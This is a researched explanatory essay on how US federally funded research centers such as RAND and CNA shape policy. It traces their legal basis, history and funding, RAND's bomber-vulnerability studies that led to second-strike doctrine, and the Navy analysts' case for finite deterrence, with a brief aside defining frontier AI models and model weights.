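# How federally funded research centers turn technical risk concepts into government policy

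## What federally funded research centers are and how their ideas reach government

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are research organizations that contractors run for United States government agencies, often for decades. Three of them design and engineer American nuclear weapons. Others mostly produce studies and advice, and words from those studies sometimes turn up later in official documents. In 1980, for example, the Center for Naval Analyses, which does this work for the Navy, began a project on electronic warfare. The project produced an idea called countertargeting, in which a fleet coordinates its electronic equipment so that the enemy's sensors cannot collect the information needed to aim weapons. According to *The Center for Naval Analyses* (Bell, 1985), a speech by the center's president, major fleet exercises over the next five years included 15 countertargeting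 events, and the fleet then published a countertargeting tactics guide.

Ideas about danger are harder to check than naval tactics, which sailors can try out. No exercise can establish how often a nuclear weapon will go off by accident, or whether a threat of retaliation will deter attack for thirty years. Officials therefore have to take more of the analysts' reasoning on trust, and the analysts' wording matters more.

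### A contract with unusual terms

The legal basis for the centers is a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a center meets a long-term research need that an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. A university, nonprofit or industrial firm runs the center, either as a separate organization or as an identifiable unit of a larger one. The agency that funds the center and is responsible for its use is called its sponsor.

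A center gets much more access to government data, staff and facilities than other contractors do, including access to private suppliers' confidential data. In exchange, it must work objectively and independently in the public interest, avoid organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with private firms, because a company that could see its rivals' cost data could underbid them.

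The relationship is also meant to be long-term, with agreements that run for up to five years and can be renewed for up to five years at a time. The FAR's rationale is that continuity attracts good staff and that people who know an agency well can answer its questions quickly. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has remained objective. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew. The agency that funds a center therefore also judges its independence, which is one source of the long-running disputes over how independent the centers are.

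The government is now replacing the text of 35.017. In July 2025 the council in charge of the FAR issued a plain-language version, *FAR Overhaul*, in which the rules for centers become Subpart 35.4. The Energy Department, which sponsors the nuclear weapons laboratories, adopted it the next month in its *Class Deviation Findings and Determination* (2025). Defense contracting officers have used it since February 1, 2026, under *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, issued by the Department of War, a second name the Defense Department has used since 2025. The permanent rule is still a proposal, which the council published on September 18, 2026 and took comments on until October 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

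The centers keep nearly all their old rules, but one statement of intent has become a ban. In the older text, it was "not the Government's intent" that a center use its privileged access to compete with the private sector. In the new text, centers "must not" do so. The Energy Department described the changes to the center rules as plain-language improvements, and this one probably matters little in practice, because sponsoring agreements already had to contain such a prohibition.

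### Where the centers came from and how big they are

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service background paper (Gallo, 2026), traces these centers to the Second World War. The government needed scientists quickly, but its own pay and hiring rules made them hard to recruit. Contractors did not have to follow those rules. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, both founded for the atomic bomb project, are still run by contractors.

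Officials first called these centers Federal Contract Research Centers. The present name dates from November 1967, when the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology sent the science agencies a memorandum listing the criteria. A center had to get at least 70 percent of its money from the federal government, typically from one agency, in a relationship lasting about five years or more. It also needed an average yearly budget of at least $500,000. The White House's procurement office revised the policy in 1984, and the rules entered the Federal Acquisition Regulation in 1990.

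As of February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored 41 centers, including 16 sponsored by the Energy Department and 10 by the Defense Department. The federal government paid for over $31 billion of research at the centers in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), up from nearly $6 billion in fiscal year 2001, both in 2024 dollars. The centers' share of all federally funded research spending rose from 5 percent in 1953 to 17 percent in 2024. Growth has since slowed. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* puts total spending for 2025 at $31.8 billion, up about a third of one percent, with 98.4 percent of it federally funded.

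The government sorts the centers into three types:

- Research and development laboratories, of which there are 26, invent and prototype new technology.
- Study and analysis centers, of which there are 10, give independent analysis and advice on policy and strategy.
- Systems engineering and integration centers, of which there are 5, help agencies specify, assemble and test complicated systems.

Influence on policy is not proportional to spending across these types. The ten study and analysis centers together spent about $885 million in federal research money in 2024, based on figures in Gallo's list, which was under 3 percent of the total. The three nuclear weapons laboratories spent about $10.7 billion. Yet much of the vocabulary of American nuclear strategy came from the study and analysis centers, while the laboratories' ideas more often became hardware.

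| Contractor | Center | Sponsor | Federal research spending, fiscal 2024 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Project Air Force | Defense | 47.8 |
| RAND | Arroyo Center (for the Army) | Defense | 37.7 |
| RAND | National Defense Research Institute | Defense | 71.5 |
| RAND | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | 77.6 |
| CNA | Center for Naval Analyses | Defense | 100.0 |
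| Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) | Systems and Analyses Center | Defense | 234.6 |
| IDA | Center for Communications and Computing | Defense | 85.2 |
| IDA | Science and Technology Policy Institute | National Science Foundation | 12.0 |
| Triad National Security | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Energy | 3,918.3 |
| Lawrence Livermore National Security | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Energy | 2,188.8 |
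| National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Sandia National Laboratories | Energy | 4,584.0 |

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives. Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a weapon, including its locks and safety devices. IDA is a nonprofit whose main center works for the Secretary of Defense's office rather than for one of the military services.

A center is separate from the contractor that runs it, and the contractor can change. In 2018 the Energy Department awarded the contract to run Los Alamos to a new operator, Triad, after health and safety problems under the previous one. The University of California was a member of both operators.

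### RAND and CNA

RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, a research contract that the Army Air Forces placed with the Douglas Aircraft Company in California. The name is short for "research and development". In 1948 the project left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit corporation, partly because working for an aircraft manufacturer created a conflict of interest for people advising on which aircraft to buy. Its Air Force contract continues today as Project Air Force.

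RAND is larger than its four federal centers. The ban on competing with private firms applies to a center but not to its parent organization, so the rest of RAND can bid for other work. RAND also takes money from other federal agencies, state and foreign governments, foundations and private donors, and it studies health care and schools as well as war. One RAND report may therefore be written to answer a question from an Air Force general, while another is funded by a foundation and has no government sponsor. This difference matters particularly for the AI concepts, because the special access and the sponsor's approval apply only to work inside the centers.

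CNA began as a group of scientists working on antisubmarine warfare in World War II. German submarines sank more than 400 ships off the American coast in the first half of 1942, and Captain Wilder Baker, who led the Atlantic Fleet's new antisubmarine unit, asked the physicist Philip Morse of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to assemble the group. According to CNA's *History*, the scientists studied the best size for a convoy, the patterns and altitudes patrol aircraft should fly, and countermeasures to acoustic torpedoes. The group had about 80 scientists by the end of the war. Admiral Ernest King and Navy Secretary James Forrestal valued an outside scientific opinion, so they kept the group going in peacetime as the Operations Evaluation Group, with MIT as the contractor.

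As weapons changed, so did the questions the group studied. In 1955 it set up a Naval Warfare Analysis Group to help the Navy's long-range planners with strategic issues such as the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. In 1962 the Navy merged the whole organization with a separate institute for long-range naval studies to form the Center for Naval Analyses. Several contractors have run the center, including the Franklin Institute and, from 1983, the Hudson Institute. In the early 1990s the center set up CNA, under which it could also work for civilian agencies.

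### What Congress limits and what auditors check

Congress has tried for decades to keep the Defense Department's centers from growing. Every year since 1993, it has included a ban on establishing new centers in the defense spending bill. A separate, permanent law bars the department from spending money on a center founded after June 1986 until 60 days after the agency head reports to Congress. The yearly ban and the staff cap described next do not apply to sponsorship decisions by civilian departments, and Homeland Security, created in 2002, now sponsors three centers.

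Congress sets a yearly limit on the "staff years of technical effort" that the Defense Department's centers may spend on its work, and the department divides that number among them. Since a staff year costs a fairly predictable amount, the cap also limits spending. Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that demand for the centers' work significantly exceeds the limit and that they postpone some projects to later years. An analyst's new study therefore has to displace another one. The limit doesn't cover work that the centers do for other agencies.

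Critics disagree about whether the government supervises the centers too little or too much. Gallo quotes a 1992 Senate subcommittee report that called federal financial controls over the centers an "inadequate, inconsistent patchwork". In 2013, three think tanks with different politics complained that the Energy Department micromanaged its laboratories. Companies that sell technical services to the government argue that they could now do much of the centers' work themselves. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon office in charge of the Defense Department's centers had no yearly information on how well they performed. This matters for how ideas reach government, because a sponsor can know that it received a study and still have no systematic record of whether anyone used it.

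### The vocabulary the analysts worked with

In the 1950s, the Air Force's overriding problem for RAND was how to prevent a nuclear war with the Soviet Union or, failing that, fight one. Preventing one meant deterrence, which is making a possible attacker expect a response so damaging that attacking is not worth it. The bombers that would deliver that response belonged to the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force responsible for long-range nuclear attack from 1946 to 1992, at first with bombers and later with land-based missiles too. A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a war and, in the strict sense, is meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. Bombers parked in the open are a tempting target for a first strike, however many bombs they could drop once in the air.

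RAND developed systems analysis to compare ways of dealing with such problems. Systems analysts asked what to buy for a war years away, compared whole systems by cost and effect, and wrote down their assumptions about the enemy. The wartime scientists around Morse had mostly studied how best to use ships and aircraft the Navy already had.

A hypothetical example shows how the method works. An air force has 100 bombers on open airfields and expects 20 to survive a surprise attack. It can spend the same money on either 50 more bombers or shelters for the 100 it has. With 150 bombers in the open, 30 survive. If shelters raise the survival rate to one half, 50 survive, so the shelters are the better purchase. But if the enemy's missiles are accurate enough to break the shelters open, only 20 sheltered bombers survive, and the extra bombers are the better purchase. The recommendation therefore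 depends on a guess about missile accuracy. A good systems analyst states that guess so that readers can dispute it, but it is lost when an official copies out only the recommendation.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so the term is hard to use in a law, which needs a test that people can apply on a given day. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but copying its weights takes only a file transfer. Unlike someone who steals a warhead design and must still build the warhead, whoever copies the weights has the model and can run it without the developer's safeguards.

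### Five routes into government

The simplest route is a study that an official requests. When the Navy first deployed the cruiser Ticonderoga, the first ship with the Aegis air defense system, the commander of the Sixth Fleet asked CNA to assess how it worked alongside other ships. Four analysts took turns aboard while the ship lay off Lebanon. They found that Aegis produced an excellent picture of the surrounding air traffic, but that other ships would have to overcome shortcomings to use it. The Navy planned to base its tactical guidelines for the cruisers on these results.

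Analysts have some say over what they study. In the 1980s CNA drew up a new twelve-month study plan every quarter and negotiated it with the second-ranking officers of the Navy and the Marine Corps. Its contract also let it spend up to 15 percent of its resources on subjects it chose. To explain why, Bell quotes Robert Frosch, an assistant secretary of the Navy, who in 1972 wanted an organization close enough to understand the Navy but "ornery enough that it will answer back".

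Research centers use briefings to reach people who will never read their studies. A general may have an hour to hear an analyst and look at charts, but not several evenings to read a long classified report. RAND's study of bomber bases in the early 1950s spread through the Air Force largely through briefings. Security clearances help because they let analysts discuss actual war plans. The drawback is that listeners remember only a few charts and a conclusion.

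Some analysts move into government. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, made Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, the Pentagon's comptroller, and Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, came to run its systems analysis staff. CNA's history credits McNamara with a management philosophy based on using systems analysis throughout the defense establishment, and people who had practiced it at RAND were now reviewing the services' budget requests. Analysts can also influence policy from temporary posts. When President Nixon set up the Gates Commission in 1969 to consider ending the draft, CNA analysts made up 40 percent of its staff, by CNA's count, and the commission unanimously recommended an all-volunteer force. CNA has also placed analysts at fleet headquarters since 1942 and has embedded others on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top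 officer. In 1985, 40 of its 180 analysts were working at Navy and Marine Corps commands, typically for two or three years.

Ideas also reach government as numbers. Once an official turns an analyst's judgment into a threshold, budget staff can apply it to every request, year after year, without reading the study behind it. Numbers therefore last longer than other forms of an idea, but people forget the assumptions behind them sooner. For example, Congress renews the cap on the centers' own staff time each year, but in 2016 the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, said it was not clear how much rigor went into dividing it up.

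The last route is public argument, which conflicts with the others. Bell compared CNA's relationship with the Navy to that of a lawyer and a client, and said the center did not exist to broadcast the Navy's problems to the world. An analyst who goes to the newspapers risks losing the sponsor's trust, but some did so anyway. In 1960, Herman Kahn of RAND published *On Thermonuclear War*, a long and widely attacked book about surviving a nuclear war. The next year he left to found the Hudson Institute, which later ran CNA. AI researchers face fewer obstacles to going public because much of their work is unclassified, private companies build the models, and a report can reach legislators and journalists on the day it appears.

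Tracing an idea along any of these routes requires knowing what its author meant, how it reached government, what officials wrote down, and what was lost on the way. For countertargeting, Bell's speech covers the idea's meaning, the trials at sea, and the guide that resulted. It doesn't cover what the guide left out, and Bell had little reason to raise this because he was describing his organization's successes to an audience at the Naval Postgraduate School. Finding what was lost usually requires comparing the analyst's paper with the official document, which for nuclear war plans often stayed secret for decades.

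## Second-strike capability: RAND's study of bomber bases

In May 1951, RAND's Charles Hitch offered a new consultant, the mathematical logician Albert Wohlstetter, a question from the Air Force's headquarters staff about how the Strategic Air Command should base itself overseas. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, recounts that he first thought the question was a routine matter of logistics but changed his mind over a weekend.

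Wohlstetter had noticed that a bomber based near the Soviet Union could be small, reach its targets quickly and fly often, but that Soviet bombers could reach its base just as easily. He could not tell in the abstract which effect was larger, so he had to work it out from the map, the aircraft and the costs. A lot of money depended on the answer. For fiscal year 1952 alone, Congress had appropriated $3.5 billion to build bases at home and abroad under the existing plan.

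Wohlstetter worked with the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the study. The team issued a summary in March 1953 and the full report, R-266, in April 1954.

### How R-266 compared bases

The existing plan relied on the B-47, a jet bomber that could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling. The Air Force expected to have about 1,600 of them in 1956, counting a reconnaissance version. In peacetime most would be stationed at about 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all would fly to about 70 overseas bases and fight from there, because the bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industrial targets.

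In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues judged bases by four distances and calculated how each distance affected the money and aircraft needed.

The first was the distance from the base to the target. A B-47 could fly farther if tankers refueled it in the air, but each additional tanker added less range than the one before. Reaching a target 3,600 nautical miles away cost three times as much as reaching one at 1,750, and the cost rose to five times as much at 4,200 and ten times at 5,200. Landing to refuel at an overseas base was far cheaper, because building and running such a base added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s.

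The second distance ran from the base to a good place to enter Soviet air defenses. Bombers flying straight from the United States would arrive from the north, so the Soviets could mass their fighters there. Bombers that refueled at bases around the edge of the Soviet Union could also come from the south at night, when Soviet fighters would be much less effective. The Soviets would then have to spread out their fighters.

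The third was the distance from American supplies. Operating a wing from overseas in peacetime cost over 50 percent more than operating it at home. Once a base was overseas, though, extra distance made little difference to the cost.

The bases' distance from Soviet airfields shifted the study's focus from costs to whether the bombers would survive an attack. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar could give little warning. The team expected a 40-kiloton bomb (equal to 40,000 tons of TNT) to destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft on most bases. Bases at home were also in danger, and in a surprise attack with 120 Soviet bombs, the Strategic Air Command could lose 75 to 85 percent of its medium bombers on the ground. Adequate warning would cut the loss to less than 20 percent, but many home bases were too close to the edge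 of the radar network to get it.

The team then asked what each of four ways of basing the force would cost if the force had to destroy a set of Soviet industrial targets while under attack. They assumed the Soviets would have some freedom to exploit each system's weaknesses.

| Basing system | Result |
|---|---|
| Fight from overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Second best if the Soviets used 30 bombs against the bases, but as costly as air refueling if they used 120 |
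| Fight from overseas bases farther back | Worst, because it combined the cost of long flights with heavy losses on the ground |
| Fight from the United States and refuel in the air | In a first comparison, 3.2 times the cost of refueling on the ground |
| Fight from the United States and refuel on the ground overseas | Cheapest, and little affected by the size of the Soviet attack |

Wohlstetter and his colleagues recommended the last of these. A bomber would need to spend only two or three hours at a refueling base near Soviet territory. If the Air Force had more such bases than it needed, a Soviet attack on them would usually hit empty runways.

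The team also preferred this system because it depended less on guesses about the enemy. Parking bombers farther apart stops helping when the enemy's bombs get bigger, and adding bases stops helping when the enemy builds more bombs. A bomber that has already left is safe in both cases. The team found a better way to protect the overseas bases, which raised the cost of each bomber purchased by 30 percent but lowered the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 percent. They still advised against relying on it, because it would work only if Soviet strength stayed within limits that nobody could guarantee.

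The team acknowledged limits in R-266. They considered only bombers that the Air Force already planned to buy, and most of their calculations used a single set of industrial targets. They conceded that nearby bases had an advantage for bombing an advancing army's supply lines. They were also measuring how much destruction a given sum would buy, and deterrence was a secondary concern. Vick and Ashby observe in *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, RAND's 2021 history of its work on air bases, that R-266 did not explicitly discuss the strategic consequences of the weaknesses it described.

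### What the Air Force accepted in 1953

The recommendation met resistance in the Pentagon and in the Strategic Air Command, whose plan it would overturn. Wohlstetter and his colleagues spent months briefing the Air Staff and the Air Force's commands. An Air Staff committee reviewed the study, finished its report on September 1, 1953, and gave a favorable account to the Air Force Council, a senior body that advised the chief of staff. The council debated the recommendation with Wohlstetter present. By late 1953 it had endorsed its main elements, and the chief of staff and Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott had approved the decision.

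The decision paper of November 2, 1953, was titled "Vulnerability of the Strategic Striking Complex". The Air Staff had asked where to put bases, and two years later the Air Force was making decisions about bomber survival. By April 1954, R-266 referred to the old plan as the "formerly programmed" system.

RAND did not cause all of these changes. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the change in plans to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons. They also noted that the Air Force already intended to operate its heavy bombers from the United States and had a plan for evacuating its bases there on warning.

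The Air Force also changed RAND's advice. It kept its bombers at home but chose to refuel them in the air, which RAND had found to be much more expensive than refueling on the ground. Vick and Ashby give three reasons. Air Force leaders believed, correctly, that the government would pay for tankers because nuclear forces were such a high priority. The Soviet hydrogen bomb made overseas refueling bases more vulnerable than RAND had assumed. And General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, wanted more of the large B-52 bombers and less dependence on foreign bases. So the generals accepted RAND's account of the danger but rejected its argument about cost, which had taken up much of the report. In 1960 most American bombers still could not attack the Soviet Union without some use of overseas bases.

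### R-290 and the power to strike back

The team began a second study in September 1953, this time mainly about bombers in the United States and the intercontinental missiles that both countries were developing. The resulting RAND report, R-290 (1956), was explicitly about deterrence and bore the title *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*.

Many officials assumed that a Soviet attack would be huge, head for American cities and industry, and so give plenty of warning. They were reassured by war games in which the Soviet attack devastated the United States but American bombers still got away to retaliate. RAND objected that the designers of these games had usually fixed the amount of warning in advance, whereas a sensible enemy would try to minimize it.

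RAND's analysts, working with Air Force officers who had flown bombers, used maps to plan hypothetical Soviet attacks, choosing routes and altitudes and accounting for winds and navigation errors. In one attack set in 1956, 148 bombers flew low along routes with little radar coverage. They set off 102 bombs, and the United States lost 95 percent of the aircraft it could have used to retaliate. In another, 56 bombers crossed the border mostly one at a time, in darkness and among ordinary air traffic, and destroyed or damaged 86 percent of the Strategic Air Command's bombers.

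RAND traced these results to four weaknesses:

1. The bombers and their bombs were at a small number of places that were easy to damage and poorly defended, so an attack could be small enough to escape recognition.
2. The radar network had large gaps, particularly in the south.
3. Crews took too long to respond to a warning, even if they only had to move their aircraft to safety.
4. Bombers that did escape had few prepared places to go, and a second raid could stop them from regrouping and striking back.

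The RAND study proposed about fifty measures to reduce the bombers' vulnerability to attack. It recommended that the Air Force extend radar coverage to the south and put its bases well inside it. It also recommended keeping more crews ready to leave, preparing other airfields where bombers could land and reload, and building shelters against missile attack. One of the cheaper ideas was a bomb alarm, a set of 336 detectors around the bases that would alert all the other bases as soon as a nuclear weapon exploded at one. RAND estimated that the alarm would cost $3 million to develop and install and $300,000 a year to maintain.

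The measures depended on each other. Bombers could escape an attack, for example, only if radar gave enough warning and crews could take off quickly. Together the measures would cost about 5 percent of planned government spending on the Strategic Air Command and its defense. The immediate commitment RAND wanted was less than $60 million, for items that would take a long time to develop.

### Why a larger force can deter less

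The United States usually responded to a new Soviet bomber by building a similar one or producing more of an existing model. RAND argued that matching the Soviets plane for plane was "in the strict sense, irrelevant to the problem of deterrence", because an attacker who strikes first needs to worry only about the bombers that survive.

In a hypothetical example, Country A has 600 bombers in the open, 30 at each of 20 bases, and no useful warning system. An enemy drops one bomb on each of 19 bases and destroys everything there, leaving Country A with 30 bombers. Country B has only 300 bombers, 15 at each of its 20 bases, but it has reliable radar and keeps a third of its crews ready to take off within 15 minutes. The same attack destroys 190 of its bombers, but the 100 on alert escape and another 10 survive at the base that was not hit. Country B can therefore retaliate with 110 bombers, more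 than three times as many as Country A. Without reliable radar and alert crews, Country A would need 2,200 bombers on the same bases to have 110 survive.

The enemy's incentives differ too. If it waits, Country A might attack it with 600 bombers, but if it strikes first, it faces only 30, which gives it a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. Against Country B, striking first still leaves 110 bombers able to hit back. RAND concluded that a large, unprotected force would invite attack, because the Soviets could win only by going first. It also thought that both sides could protect their forces, and that this possibility was the most important source of stability between them.

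The example depends on the 15 minutes. If a missile arrives in ten, Country B loses its alert bombers as well. For this reason, RAND also wanted shelters, and the Air Force later recommended keeping some B-52s in the air at all times.

### Which measures the Air Force adopted

RAND gave many of its recommendations to the relevant Air Force offices before R-290 came out, and some offices were already acting on them in September 1956. RAND was not the only source of some of the most visible changes. The Air Force already planned to spread its bombers from 29 American bases to 55 by 1962, and to keep up to a third of the bombers on alert. RAND supported the extra bases if they were inside the radar network, but warned against relying on them. Even 330 bases, a number proposed the year before, would not be enough, because the Soviets could make bombs faster than the United States could build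 bases.

Fail-safe, which Zarate and Sokolski list among R-290's recommendations, let commanders protect their bombers without first deciding to fight. The bombers take off on an uncertain warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they receive a definite order to go on. If commanders instead waited for certain proof of an attack, they might lose the bombers, and if they ordered an attack on a false alarm, they might start a war. The procedure does not work for missiles because they cannot turn back.

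| Measure | RAND's view | What the Air Force did |
|---|---|---|
| Fight from bases in the United States | Recommended in 1953 | Accepted in late 1953 |
| Refuel on the ground overseas | Recommended in 1953 | Relied mainly on tankers instead |
| Use more American bases | Supported in 1956, with conditions | Had begun the program by 1956, aiming at 55 bases |
| Keep some bombers on alert | Wanted faster responses in 1956 | Had bombers in Spain ready to leave within 15 minutes by September 1958 |
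| Fail-safe | Recommended in 1956 | Adopted in spring 1958 |
| Shelters for bombers | Recommended in 1956 against missiles | Preferred warning, alert and dispersal |

Shelters accounted for most of the cost of a group of measures that RAND priced at $1.75 billion over six years. In 1959 a RAND analyst, William Capron, was still calling for shelters in a paper titled *Let's Build a B-52 Shelter Now*.

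Proposals to protect missiles were more successful. In 1956 the Air Force planned to put its first 120 intercontinental missiles in the open, in a few large clusters. RAND calculated that 24 Soviet missiles could destroy 80 percent of them. Engineers had generally believed that no structure could withstand a blast pressure of more than 30 or 40 pounds per square inch. Paul Weidlinger, an engineer working with Wohlstetter's team, designed an underground silo that could withstand 200 pounds per square inch. In 1960 General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, told Congress that missile sites had to be hardened because he could not imagine launching missiles on radar evidence alone.

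### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

R-266 and R-290 were both secret. Wohlstetter made their argument public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which RAND issued as a paper in November 1958 and the journal *Foreign Affairs* published in shorter form in January 1959. He argued against the common belief that hydrogen bombs on both sides automatically prevented war, and against the more careful view, known as minimum deterrence, that a few surviving weapons would be easy to secure.

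Wohlstetter replied that a force must overcome six obstacles to retaliate. It must operate safely in peacetime, without accidents or ruinous false alarms. It must survive an attack. Its leaders must identify the attacker and get an order through to the survivors. The survivors must reach enemy territory, get past fighters and missiles, and destroy targets that may be hardened or underground.

Losses at each stage compound. Suppose that, out of 1,000 bombers, 30 percent survive the attack, 80 percent of those receive the order, 80 percent of those reach enemy territory and half of those get through the defenses. Only 96 can drop their bombs. A government that counts its 1,000 bombers before the war can therefore badly overestimate how many could strike back.

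Wohlstetter also treated deterrence as a comparison of risks. A government might launch a very dangerous attack if waiting looked worse. He was thinking of Japan in 1941, which attacked Pearl Harbor when its leaders saw the alternative as slow defeat. Soviet leaders facing disaster in a smaller war or a revolt in Eastern Europe might likewise consider a surprise attack if they thought it would succeed.

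The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, whose views Wohlstetter had criticized, answered in 1962 that Wohlstetter had not thought hard enough about what nuclear war would mean or imagined himself giving the order. Blackett had a point, because Wohlstetter could calculate how many bombers would survive but not how many would be enough to frighten a Soviet leader, and even a few hydrogen bombs on cities would be a catastrophe. The Japanese example shows that governments sometimes take terrible gambles, but not that they would take one against nuclear weapons.

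The phrase "second-strike capability" came out of this work. Zarate and Sokolski credit Wohlstetter and his colleagues with coining both "first strike" and "second strike". *On the Value of Overseas Bases* (Wohlstetter, 1960) defined second-strike capability as the ability to strike back "even after a well coordinated surprise attack". Officials had accepted the idea before they used the phrase. In 1956 Donald Quarles, by then Secretary of the Air Force, said that American forces must be able to respond with devastating power after a sudden atomic attack. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara used the phrase in a San Francisco speech in September 1967, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union had built up their second-strike capability so far that neither could gain a first-strike capability.

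### How many bombers, and how strong an enemy

RAND had declined to say how large the American force should be, and wrote that R-290 could not help anyone decide whether the country needed "more, less, or the planned number of B-52's". It recommended spending about 5 percent of the money on protection at every force size it had studied. It also warned that exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength might encourage Americans to copy them.

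In 1957 Wohlstetter briefed the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts that advised President Eisenhower. Its report that November gave priority to protecting the Strategic Air Command, as RAND had, but also proposed raising the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. By 1960 politicians were arguing about the missile gap, which compared the two sides' weapons before any attack. R-290 had advised against that comparison.

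The arguments for protecting the force and for enlarging it were easy to combine because R-290 did not specify how large a force would be enough. If a third of a protected force survives an attack, doubling the force doubles the survivors. Anyone who already believed that the United States needed a stronger deterrent could accept RAND's case for protection and also ask for more weapons.

Critics could later argue that the danger had been much smaller than RAND supposed. One of R-290's hypothetical attacks for 1961 used 250 Soviet intercontinental missiles. A September 1961 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, put the number of Soviet launchers for such missiles at 10 to 25.

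RAND had anticipated the charge of alarmism. It said it had generally credited the Soviets with less capability than the intelligence estimates did, and it made generous assumptions about American defenses, for instance that American fighters would be about five times as effective as in a recent exercise. The hypothetical attack by 148 bombers used only about a fifth of the estimated Soviet long-range force. RAND also said it did not think an attack was imminent.

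This defense is only partly convincing, because a cautious reading of an inflated estimate can still be too high. The reading used for the missile attack was at least ten times too high, which made the case for expensive bomber shelters in 1961 correspondingly weaker. But much of R-290's argument did not depend on a large Soviet force. One bomber over an undefended base could destroy dozens of aircraft, and 24 missiles would have been enough to destroy most of the 120 American missiles that the Air Force had planned to leave in the open. Even the low 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles was close to 24.

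## Counterforce and finite deterrence: Air Force and Navy analysts at odds

RAND had shown the Air Force how to protect its bombers but had declined to say how many it needed. By 1959 two groups of analysts disagreed about how large the nuclear force should be. Those working for the Navy thought a small force was enough, provided most of it was hidden in submarines and aimed at a short list of cities and government centers. RAND analysts thought the United States also had to be able to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles, a policy known as counterforce, and that this would take more weapons than the country planned to buy. Each view suited the service that paid for the analysis, since the Navy was building missile submarines and the Air Force had the bombers and intercontinental missiles.

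### The Navy's case for a small force

The Navy's answer grew out of a decision about Polaris, a nuclear missile that it planned to launch at sea. The Naval Warfare Analysis Group, which CNA's forerunner had set up in 1955, had to work out what should carry the missile. Its first study, *Introduction of the Fleet Ballistic Missile into Service* (1957), compared submarines with warships, seaplanes and missile ships disguised as merchant vessels.

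The analysts advised against relying on surface ships because a large enough attack could overwhelm any fleet's defenses. A commander could launch his missiles before his ships sank only by deciding for himself that a serious attack had begun, and no one could recall the missiles if he was wrong. A nuclear-powered submarine could wait to fire because the Soviets would have great trouble finding it. The group proposed having six by 1965, at an initial cost of about $1.4 billion, and warned against taking money from the Navy's other missions to buy more. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, accepted the study as the basis of Navy planning.

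The analysts were willing to accept a first missile that would miss its target by more than four miles half the time. That was accurate enough for an attack on Moscow, which they called the most obvious target, but such a missile had little chance of destroying a buried launch site. The Navy's new weapon was therefore better suited to threatening cities than to counterforce.

In December 1957 Rear Admiral Roy Johnson, who headed the Navy's long-range planning staff, circulated *Adaptation of the National Military Posture to the Era of Nuclear Parity*, a top-secret paper his staff had written with the group. An earlier Navy study had tried to find the smallest useful list of targets. Johnson's analysts thought this was the wrong question, because the services disagreed about what the weapons were for. They held that the purpose was to deter a general war, and that preparing to win one had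 to come second.

They argued that deterrence required the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". They estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. Each of the first ten would therefore cause, on average, three times as many casualties as each of the next ninety, presumably because the attacker would hit the largest cities first. As a guide for planners, they suggested that casualties much above 30 percent of a city's population were militarily wasteful, and that the cities on the list might contain two-thirds of the Soviet urban population. Together, these figures imply casualties of about a fifth of all Soviet city dwellers. Any remaining weapons would go to major military and industrial targets.

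Like RAND in 1956, Johnson's analysts expected more stability if both the United States and the Soviet Union had forces that could survive a surprise attack, and they thought the result could be a "stable stalemate". They concluded that the Strategic Air Command should give up any plan that depended on the United States attacking first. They would rather be certain of delivering a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its current striking power than keep the whole force exposed. They accepted that a stalemate would leave the Soviets freer to start small wars, so they asked for more conventional forces. They thought the West had abandoned Hungary in 1956 mainly because it had too few divisions in Europe.

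Finite deterrence got its name in March 1959, when Commander Paul Backus published a prize essay, "Finite Deterrence, Controlled Retaliation", in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. The magazine's retrospective column, *Where We Were*, later called the essay a watershed. Burr (2009), in *How Much is Enough?*, credits Backus with the term, though Gerard Smith, a State Department official, had proposed a "finite" list of targets in a secret memorandum that January.

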